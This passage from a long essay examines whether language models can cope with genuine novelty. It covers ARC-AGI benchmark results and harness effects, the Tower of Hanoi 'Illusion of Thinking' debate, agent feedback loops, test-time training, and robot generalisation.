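0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 3 0   →    0 3 4 3 0
0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0

Example 2
0 3 0 3 0        0 3 0 3 0
0 3 0 3 0   →    0 3 0 3 0
0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0

New grid
3 3 3 3 3
3 0 0 0 3   →    ?
3 3 3 0 3
0 0 3 3 3
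```

The intended rule is to fill any area that green completely encloses, so the four black cells in the middle of the new grid turn yellow. Most people would probably try this rule early, because they see the green shape as a container. A solver might instead guess that a black cell turns yellow if it has green on its left and right, but two such cells stay black in Example 2. Requiring green on all four sides fits both examples but would leave the new grid unchanged. A solver may submit two answers for each new grid, which helps when more than one rule fits.

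ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every one was solvable, but TechCrunch reported at the launch that people got only about 60% of the answers right.

### A game without instructions

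ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and nothing moves until she presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells her what the keys do, which cells she controls or what counts as winning. This is the third of the four grades of novelty.

One of the games, called tu93, resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model Astra played this game with software that let it write and run code. Astra started with a program for finding its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. In another game, which had extending and rotating parts, Astra played without code and kept notes in its own shorthand,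 such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the first number in each pair is a colour.

The first level of each game is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a green cell never means "go". They also ran automated tests to keep out levels that a player could win by pressing keys at random.

To score well, a model has to finish each level in few actions. Its score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a person takes and a is the number the model takes, with a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that matched people on the first level and then got stuck would score 1/15, or about 7%.

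### The record so far

The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 a contest entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. Results like this don't refute step 3, because the weights change. OpenAI's o3 is a better counterexample because it reasoned at length before it answered, with its weights fixed. It scored 87.5% in December 2024, using an enormous amount of computation.

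The best score on ARC-AGI-2 was about 4% when it launched in March 2025. By July 2026 the best verified score was 92.5%, and in September OpenAI reported 95.0% for Astra. Contest entries, which have to run offline on limited hardware, improved almost as much. The 2025 winner scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), and the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

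Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. The ARC Prize Foundation reports two kinds of score, which differ in the harness it uses.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
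| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses run the same model weights. With the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry from one turn to the next, and it loses its hidden reasoning. With the Provider Adapter harness, the developer's own software keeps the hidden reasoning between turns and compresses the older parts of a long session.

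The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning switched off, but 62.7% with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. (With reasoning off, it could presumably still write notes in its visible replies.) The article also corrects a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

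OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled when it kept its reasoning and compressed its history. Sol then finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

These results suggest that many of the early failures were due to memory. A model that works out what a lever does, then loses most of its earlier reasoning, may have to work it out again. But memory can't explain all the failures, because the Standard scores also rose from 0.50% to 81.2% in nine months. Whether the software around a model should count as part of what the test measures is a separate question.

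### What the scores show

The rules of the hidden games can't have been in Astra's weights unless the games leaked or were close copies of others in its training. If neither happened, a model with frozen weights can discover how an unfamiliar game works, remember it and use it on harder levels. This is much stronger evidence against step 3 than the mixed results with random walks on a grid. Models did better there when the prompt stated the layout, and Astra's notes may help in the same way, since they record its discoveries as explicit rules it can reread.

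How much the scores prove depends largely on what the models had practised. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta while solving a grid puzzle. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt hadn't mentioned them, so the model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. The foundation suspects that developers, on purpose or not, trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Developers can easily do this by having a model write new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over.

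Such a model may have practised almost every type of rule before the test. If so, its intelligence by Chollet's formula is lower than its score suggests, because it has had so much experience.

Hidden sets protect against memorised answers but not against this kind of practice. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The foundation keeps half of the hidden games for contests and uses the other half to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It deliberately made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different from them. This seems to have limited the benefit of narrow preparation, at least. One contest entrant told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not predict leaderboard scores well. In another test, researchers designed a harness for three public games and then tried it on others. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score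 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another game.

This is also why scores from harness developers should be treated with caution. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Opus 5 with the company's own software. But a program that only replays recorded human moves scores 100% on the public games.

The rise from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months could come from practice on imitations or from general improvement, and outsiders can't tell how much the developers of Astra or Fable trained on games of this type. If practice explains most of the rise, the models may do much worse in a different format, whereas general improvement should let them do well in new formats from the start. ARC-AGI-3 was a new format in March, and the best models failed at it. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three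 systematic reasoning errors* reports that two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1%. This supports the critics, though the harness was part of the problem.

The novelty of the games is also debatable. The designers rejected a pair of games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. If each separate solution had 100 lines, a pair with a joint program of 110 lines would pass, even though the two games would share most of their logic. The designers also used their own judgement, but the formal test rules out little more than near-duplicates.

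More importantly for the argument from fixed concepts, the tests don't require new basic concepts. The designers wanted people without special knowledge to be able to solve them, so the puzzles and games use ideas that nearly everyone has. Mithil Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch that gets 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and says in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by searching for short rules. Neither system has anything like a person's stock of concepts. The solver needs to quickly find a new combination of familiar concepts.

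The games also don't reach the fourth grade of novelty, where treating the situation as a game is the mistake. When the benchmark launched, the ARC Prize Foundation began its instructions by telling every model that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. The foundation acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't regard Astra as AGI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own everyday work. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the Astra model that gets full marks on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

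### Comparisons with people

The claim that "humans can solve 100%" means that at least two of the ten people given each game finished all its levels. The foundation kept only games that met this standard. It is quite possible that no single person could finish all the games. For each level, the human action counts also include only people who completed it, so the average member of the public would score well below 100%.

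With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models could finish the games. It now finds that models either don't understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people do.

But the comparison favours players who take their time between actions. The foundation paid people for attending and for each game they solved, with a limit of 20 to 30 minutes per game, so they had good reason to press a key and see what happened. A model can think for any length of time between actions, and, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, the scoring does not count internal computation. Astra clearly needed little experience of each game, which Chollet's E is meant to measure, but the knowledge it brought to the game, P, is unknown and probably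 vast.

Models are also more expensive for now. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The people in the study cost about $13 per attempt, plus $5 if they succeeded.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, when the best models still did badly on ARC-AGI-2, researchers at Apple seemed to show that even simple puzzles were too hard for them. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues used four kinds of puzzle to test models that reason before they answer, and made each puzzle gradually bigger. The models did well up to a certain size and then failed almost completely. Near that size they also began to reason less, although they were well below their limit on output length.

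The best-known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disc to its destination, then the n − 1 discs onto it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Marcus reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved fewer than 80% of the puzzles with 7 discs and almost none with 8. He thought this confirmed a point he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it.

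However, the puzzle gets longer without getting newer. The rules and the method are the same for 8 discs as for 3, and both are all over the internet. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole solution right with probability p to the power of the number of moves. For p = 99.9%:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
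|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A model that is almost always right about the next move will look incompetent on long puzzles. But length doesn't fully explain Apple's results, because the model's accuracy per move, p, also fell. An 80% success rate with 7 discs implies that p is about 99.8%, and at that rate the model should still solve about 64% of the puzzles with 8 discs. For the success rate to drop to 5%, p would have to fall to about 98.8%. This small drop could happen because there are more discs to keep track of or because the model cuts its reasoning short.

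Marcus quotes Mirzadeh's reply that the models did no better when the researchers gave them the method, so that they only had to follow it. This makes it less likely that the models failed because they lacked a concept. If the difficulty is carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake, explaining the steps won't help much. Marcus concedes that many people also fail with 8 discs, but says AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. That is a reasonable goal, but it is a different standard from coping with novelty.

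Alex Lawsen pointed out two flaws in the paper's tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). First, the models had to write out every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens a move, 15 discs would take more than 300,000. The limit explains failures with 13 or more discs but not with 8, which take only about 2,500 tokens. Second, the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, yet the researchers counted the models' answers as failures. Lawsen wrote the reply with Claude, partly as a joke, and later admitted that it contained mistakes, but he was right about the impossible puzzles.

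When Lawsen asked models to write a program that prints the moves, instead of listing the moves themselves, they wrote a correct one. Song, Yue and Zhang reported in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025) that reasoning models did much better on these puzzles with a code interpreter and somewhere to store intermediate results. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, found that models still had trouble with around 8 discs even when the output limit was not the problem, but could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the impossible cases were removed.

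One of Apple's results does bear on novelty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that this version of the river crossing is rare on the web. Rarity may not be the only reason for the failure, since a river crossing also requires more search and is less routine than the Tower of Hanoi.

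### Simple failures and altered riddles

In April 2025 the writer Kaj Sotala described several easy tasks that models got wrong, and argued that AGI would need qualitative breakthroughs. One was a sliding puzzle with six shapes on a three-by-three board. It can be solved in 15 moves and no fewer, because the distances from the shapes to their targets add up to 15. Models made illegal moves or lost track of the board. Sotala was at first about 70% confident that training models to reason wouldn't fix such failures, but he lowered this to 30% at most after a discussion with readers. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the same week, and readers found that both could solve the puzzle, o3 by writing a search program.

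Altered riddles are a better test of whether a model is reasoning or remembering. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "he is my son." The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. When the riddle instead stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, several models in 2024 still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

Fair Observer's *Where Is the AGI in LLMs if They Cannot Cross the River?* (2025) describes a more elaborate example. In the original puzzle, a man has to take a tiger, a goat and some hay across a river, one at a time, without leaving the tiger with the goat or the goat with the hay. The new version adds a bucket of meat, which the tiger will eat, and a rule that hay and meat protect each other when they are together. This makes the puzzle easier, because the man can take the goat, the meat, the hay and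 the tiger across in that order without bringing anything back. GPT-4o found a valid solution in only 2 of 13 attempts. It nearly always began as in the original puzzle, by taking the goat and then the tiger and bringing the goat back. Without the protection rule, the puzzle is impossible because every first trip leaves something to be eaten, but GPT-4o kept proposing solutions.

The testers had a stake in the result because they were developing a logic engine to correct such mistakes, but the pattern is convincing. However, GPT-4o is an old model, built before developers trained models to reason at length, and checking each step would have exposed its mistake.

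People make similar errors. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Both they and GPT-4o have the concepts they need, but the question resembles a familiar one so closely that they answer the familiar one instead. A completely unfamiliar game doesn't cause this error, which may be part of the reason a model can do well on ARC-AGI-3 and still get a puzzle about a goat wrong.

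## Do tools, feedback and memory give a language model the situatedness critics ask for?

GPT-4o might have noticed its mistakes in the river puzzle if it had received feedback when the tiger ate the goat. A person who acts out the puzzle with toys gets this kind of feedback, and so does a language model that can run a simulation of the river. Step 4 of the argument from fixed concepts is that new concepts come only from situated engagement with the world. Whether tools, feedback and memory provide such engagement depends on what critics mean by "situated", and they use the word in at least four ways.

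| What an agent needs | Who considers it necessary | What has it now |
|---|---|---|
| A body | Dreyfus | Robots, some of which run on transformers |
| A loop of acting and observing | Mackworth, for common sense | Coding agents, game-playing agents and many robots |
| Stakes of its own | Jaeger; Roli and colleagues | Living things, but no AI system by Jaeger's standard |
| A history that changes it | Researchers who want models to keep learning after release | Models whose weights change during use and, to a degree, agents that keep notes |

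An agent can have some of these without the others. A coding agent acts and observes without a body. A welding robot that repeats one recorded movement has a body but may observe nothing. A robot vacuum that drives back to its charger keeps itself running in a small way, but it has no stakes in Jaeger's sense because its designers gave it that goal. Tools and memory can't provide stakes either, because Jaeger requires an agent that makes and maintains itself. The case for requiring stakes rests on the arguments about organisms, but researchers can test what the other three contribute.

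### How an agent loop works

An agent, as AI developers use the word, is a model plus a harness that carries out some of the model's output as actions. It works like this:

1. The harness puts the task and a list of available commands into the context.
2. The model writes some text, which ends with a command, such as one that opens a file or runs a test.
3. The harness carries out the command in the environment, which might be a computer, a game or a laboratory.
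4. The harness adds the result to the context.
5. The model continues from the longer context, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

The context after step t is c_(t+1) = (c_t, a_t, o_t). The model produces the action a_t from its weights and the context so far, but the environment supplies the observation o_t.

Suppose an online shop asks an agent why its website charged a customer $5,011.50 for a pair of headphones and a book. The agent opens the function that adds up an order:

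```
def total(items):
    return sum(item["price"] for item in items)
```

The function looks fine. The model could guess that the customer ordered a hundred pairs of headphones, or that the website confused two currencies, but nothing in the code favours either guess. So it prints the two records:

```
{"group": "electronics", "price": 4999}
{"group": "books", "price": 12.50}
```

The shop evidently stores electronics prices in cents and book prices in dollars. The agent changes the function to divide electronics prices by 100, runs it again and gets $62.49.

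No training text contained this shop's convention, so even a model that had memorised the entire internet would have had to look. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach, with agents answering questions about a database that has deliberately obscure names and inconsistent price formats. Feedback of this kind shows that a language model can draw on more than what people wrote before its training ended. It doesn't show that the model gained a concept, because the model already knew about cents and dollars and only lacked a fact about how they were used here.

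A loop could also supply the kind of evidence that leads people to new concepts. A child who pours water from a wide glass into a narrow one sees the level rise although nobody added any water, which gives her a reason to separate volume from height. An agent in a simulated kitchen could make the same observation, but the loop alone doesn't determine whether the model would then draw the distinction.

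### Why several attempts are not one shot

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and something reliably recognises a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 16 attempts produce at least one success 81% of the time. If the chance is only 0.01%, 25,600 attempts still produce at least one 92% of the time. A success found this way can be extremely useful to someone who needs a faster program, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do with a single attempt.

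It wouldn't be fair to count every use of the loop as an extra attempt. A human programmer would also print the shop's records and rerun the function, and neither action does any harm. The important distinction is between actions that leave the agent free to try again and actions that commit it. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to split last month's electricity bill in a simulated payment app. It read that the bill was $119, found three roommates and requested $31.25 from each of them instead of $29.75, a quarter of the bill. With real roommates, the agent would have sent three wrong requests before it had a chance to learn from the mistake.

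Feedback can also arrive too late, or concern something the agent had no way to know. Another task asked agents to group loans by type of card and count them. Agents that checked the database correctly found 16 gold loans and 154 others, but the grader required the 154 in the first row, and the instructions hadn't mentioned any order. Each of the four versions of the agent that the researchers compared failed all 16 attempts. An agent that could see why the grader rejected its answer and resubmit would probably pass, but only on its second attempt.

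### Remembering from one task to the next

A loop within one task gives an agent little history. The simplest way to give it more is to keep the record of earlier tasks in its context. In the database test by Asawa and colleagues, an agent answers 40 questions with up to 15 exploratory queries for each, and it scores higher when it uses fewer. An agent that remembers how the database stores prices can save queries on later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

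To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues also run each agent without any memory of earlier questions. The normalised gain is

(score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves when it has its history, so an agent that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it gains 15/60, or 25%. The best gain across the six kinds of task was 25.4%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context. The same model gained only 18.2% when it kept a notepad, and specialised memory software generally did worse than plain history. Agents often held on to early mistakes even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Developers have since released stronger models, but the weakness here was failing to revise beliefs enough in response to available evidence, which is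 different from ignorance.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) reports better results for an agent with fixed weights that stored verdicts and corrections from its earlier work in an external memory. The agent then solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. With the model Mistral Large, its success rate on single attempts was 2.6 times that of a version that could only look things up in a fixed collection. Stored notes can also mislead an agent. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a rule an agent learned from one kind of programming error can end up in its instructions for another kind, where it doesn't apply.

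### Training a model while it is in use

Notes change what the model reads but leave its weights unchanged. Some researchers think this is not enough. In *In-Place Test-Time Training*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) call training a model and then deploying it unchanged a fundamental limit. Their method adjusts some of the model's existing weights during use.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) did influential early work on this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, using ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. If a puzzle has three solved examples, the method hides one and trains the model to predict it from the other two, then hides another. It creates more practice material by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids. The model then attempts the real question.

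The method trains a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each puzzle and leaves the original weights unchanged. For a matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter might add a product BA, where B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. W has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have about 262,000, or 1.6% as many.

On 80 puzzles, accuracy rose from 5% to 29%. Without the flips, rotations and recolourings, the model solved 55% fewer puzzles. Much of the gain therefore depended on the researchers' knowledge that a rule in these puzzles usually still works on a rotated grid. On a set of harder language tasks, where they used no such knowledge, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%.

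Later work has used other data. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains a model on the text of its own prompt. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) has a model make thousands of attempts at a single problem and trains it on their scores. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave agents a series of related tasks and scored each agent's performance on a task before the agent could learn from that task.

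| Work | What changes | Data for the updates | Unchanged weights | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | An adapter for each puzzle | The puzzle's solved examples | 5% of puzzles | 29% |
| *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* | Some existing weights | The prompt's own text | Baseline | 2.9 to 4.1 points higher on a long-context test |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | An adapter for one problem | 25,600 scored attempts | 5,390 microseconds | 1,161 microseconds |
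| Mirtaheri and colleagues, no history in context | A lasting adapter | Scored attempts at earlier tasks | 28.8% of attempts | 37.0% |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues, history in context | A lasting adapter | Scored attempts at earlier tasks | 49.4% of attempts | 51.6% |

The last two rows are the most useful for the argument because the model, tasks and feedback are the same in both. Putting past attempts in the context helped much more than changing the weights, which counts against the view that frozen weights are the main obstacle. However, the model had only 9 billion weights and the agents faced only 109 tasks, so weight updates might matter more over months of work.

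Agents with their history in the context stopped looking up facts they already had, but they often skipped checks that the new task needed. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted answers without running a query first. Also training the agents on scored attempts brought back many of these checks. Familiarity can evidently make an agent treat a new problem as an old one, as GPT-4o did with the goat.

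The times in the table are for a program that does a particular calculation on a graphics chip. The trained model's program was faster than the best human entry in a competition, which took 1,371 microseconds. But the comparison with the frozen model, whose weights were unchanged, doesn't isolate the effect of training. Only the trained model could build on its earlier programs, and the frozen one started afresh on each of its 25,600 attempts. The competition's organisers thought that the winning program used a strategy similar to the best human ones and executed it better, so the result is impressive engineering but not a clear case of a new concept.

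Training on scored attempts also has limited use for new problems, because it can strengthen an approach that the model already tries occasionally but needs partial credit or luck to reach one that the model never tries. In the method that Mirtaheri and colleagues used, the adjustment for each attempt depends on its reward minus the average reward of its group. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so training makes each success more likely with a strength of 0.75 and each failure less likely with a strength of 0.25. If all 16 fail and the only possible scores are 0 and 1, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing.

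Partial credit can mislead too, since a promising idea may score badly at first. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a reward for curiosity, a crude artificial version of the interest organisms take in their surroundings. With this reward, the model did better than with ordinary test-time training on five of six mathematical tasks.

Weight updates don't reliably store what a model reads, either. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) adjusted some of a model's weights after every 128 tokens of a book. This lowered ordinary transformers' prediction loss on the rest of the book by 5 to 8%. But on eight tests that required finding information in long documents, models lost accuracy when they could see only the end of the document, and the updates recovered none of it. The models had picked up the style and vocabulary but not the content. Models that Saka trained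 on individual facts recalled 30% of them, compared with 80% when the facts were in the context, and their scores on school mathematics problems fell by more than 36 points.

This damage is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) notes that the forgetting gets worse the further an update moves the weights. Catastrophic forgetting is the main reason developers can't simply leave training switched on.

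Saka had much more success with a different approach. A model worked out a hidden rule about triples of numbers by asking questions. Saka then trained an adapter to make the model give the same answers without the rule in its prompt as with it. The model did almost as well as when it could read the rule, and it got no worse at mathematics. So a model can keep a conclusion it reached in its context after that context is gone. But the model had chosen the rule from a list of 24, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can think of something outside the list.

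### Robots in unfamiliar homes

If a body is what language models lack, robots that run on similar models should cope better with new situations. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs a series of commands to a robot. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a modest example of what developers want: a robot that has learned to pick up red pencils should also be able to pick up blue ones without new training.

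*π0.5* (2025) describes a model whose training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes, along with recordings of other robots and images and text from the web. The developers tested it in three real homes that were not in the data. Robots running the model consistently succeeded at tasks that took two to five minutes, such as putting dishes in the sink and clothes in the laundry basket. In mock homes, the model did about as well as a version trained on data from those same homes.

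The homes were new but the chores were familiar, so this is roughly the second grade of novelty, like chess with a changed starting array. The role of the web data counts against step 4. When the developers left it out, the robot got significantly worse at following instructions about kinds of objects that its robot data didn't include. It had apparently learned what these objects were from other people's pictures and captions, rather than from handling them, and could then pick them up.

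Robots do much worse when the task is new. According to *SAFE* (2025), most leading models then succeeded 30 to 60% of the time on real robots with unfamiliar instructions. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), π0.5 averaged 24.0% on tasks missing from its training. It could turn off a light but not close a laptop. It also scored 0% on several tasks it had trained on, such as putting a shape into a shape sorter, so novelty wasn't its only problem. Better training helps. *ROSA* (2025) reports 85% success on four real-world tasks with unfamiliar objects, containers or distractions, compared with 43% for a baseline model.

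*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used more than 100,000 hours of recorded robot movements, equal to about 23 years of experience for a person awake 12 hours a day. By its developers' own figures, the model succeeded 57.4% of the time on a broad set of simulated kitchen tasks. It improved most over earlier models on new combinations of tasks.

These results make it unlikely that a body is enough for coping with new situations. A critic can fairly reply that the robots learned mostly from recordings, much as language models learn from other people's writing, rather than by acting and seeing what happened. But this reply makes step 4 depend on the agent's history instead of its body.

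### What a bee can do

In *Are transformers truly foundational for robotics?* (npj Robotics, 2025), Marshall and Barron argue that transformers offer only a "facsimile" of autonomy. They contrast transformers with the honey bee, whose brain has fewer than a million neurons. The bee can still navigate over several kilometres, weigh up which flowers to visit and communicate with its hive. It can fly without practice and learns its way around in about 20 minutes of flights near the hive. Marshall and Barron attribute this efficiency to the brain's specialised modules for smell, vision and direction. A transformer repeats the same kind of block many times and has to learn any specialisation from vast amounts of data.

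They also claim that transformers lack models of how the world works, perform unreliably outside their training data, and can't give a reasoned explanation of their mistakes. The article is a review of other people's work, and Marshall works for Opteran, which develops robot software based on insect brains. The claim about world models now looks too strong, since Astra wrote and tested a model of how the patrols moved in an ARC-AGI-3 game.

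The bee is strong evidence that today's robots learn inefficiently. It is weaker evidence for step 4, because bees inherit their sense of direction rather than acquiring it by engaging with the world. Marshall and Barron point out that evolution "pre-trained" animal brains on a scale that no computer can match. If a bee can inherit useful distinctions from its ancestors, critics need to explain why a model can't acquire distinctions from people.

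### The frame problem as a written test

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested whether models with no body or environment could handle two classic objections to AI. The frame problem, in its broad sense, is how a system can tell what is relevant. The symbol grounding problem, named by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, is how symbols can have meaning for a system that connects them only to other symbols.

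To test how models handle the frame problem, Oka gave them ten facts about a city, including that mimosa was in bloom and that an apartment building could collapse at any moment. The models had to identify which facts affected the route to the library, then revise the route when told that a path was closed. To test symbol grounding, Oka described an imaginary object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The models had to write a story about it and describe its emotions. Each of 13 model versions answered both prompts five times.

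| Model | Frame problem (out of 60) | Symbol grounding (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 50.2 |

Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring abilities sufficient for meaningful and stable answers to these problems, but the scores don't support much of a conclusion either way. ChatGPT-4o was the only grader, including for its own answers. No people took the test or checked the grades. Oka writes that compressing a small model, Phi 3, left its answers superficially the same, yet its score on the frame problem fell from 28 to 19. Oka acknowledges that the grading needs validation.

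The tasks also leave out what makes the two problems hard. Someone told to pick out the relevant items from a list of ten doesn't have to decide what to consider in the first place. The kluben is a new combination of familiar words, and a good story about it doesn't show that any of those words connect to the world. In the agent loop, a thermometer reading does give the word "warm" at least some connection to the world. A better test of the frame problem would put an agent in a realistic environment with thousands of facts, without telling it which ones matter, and see whether it notices the building that is about to fall down.

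### The model or the system?

Suppose an agent with a code interpreter, a notebook and weights that change every night solves a problem unlike anything in its training. Critics could say its developers have conceded the architectural claim, because they had to add something to the model. Defenders would answer that people also use notebooks and computers, and that what matters is what the whole system can do.

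The critics are right that a success that depends on weight updates can't refute a claim about models without them. But it would make the claim much less important, because the updates in these experiments use standard training methods on standard transformers. If engineers can remove a barrier by continuing to run an existing training procedure, that barrier is no reason to abandon the design. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the division between training and use as giving way to a range of timescales on which a model can change. If so, the architectural claim may remain true of a kind of system that fewer and fewer people use.

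Tools are a different matter because they leave the model's weights unchanged. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that if a man with memory loss relies on a notebook as others rely on their memory, the notebook is part of his mind. Defenders of language models don't have to go that far; they only need to show that the tool didn't supply the idea. A code interpreter that runs the model's own search program adds speed and accuracy, while a harness with a built-in strategy for the game supplies part of the solution. Researchers can distinguish these two kinds of help by giving the same tools to a weaker model or by testing the same model on a different task. On ARC-AGI-3, a better harness raised Astra's score, but it did so by preserving the model's own reasoning.

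General intelligence doesn't require every kind of lasting memory. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, after which he could form almost no new memories of facts or events. He still held conversations, solved problems and scored above average on intelligence tests. He resembled a model with frozen weights, which can use what is in its context but loses it afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because he could still learn new motor skills and had lived for 27 years before the operation. But he couldn't have learned a new profession, which matters if AGI means doing most economically valuable work.

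The appeal to the whole system is less convincing when the system includes a person. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Agents with very different abilities could produce that figure. People may have mostly granted permissions or restarted crashed programs, in which case the agents did the thinking themselves. But if people had to point out that an agent was working on the wrong problem, they supplied the ability that the fourth grade of novelty requires.

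## Can a language model arrive at a scientific or mathematical concept missing from its training data?

In 1907 few physicists saw anything wrong with Newton's theory of gravity. It predicted the motions of the planets almost perfectly, and astronomers had attributed the one known discrepancy, a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, to an undiscovered planet. Albert Einstein started looking for a replacement theory anyway. By 1915 he had general relativity, in which matter curves space and time.

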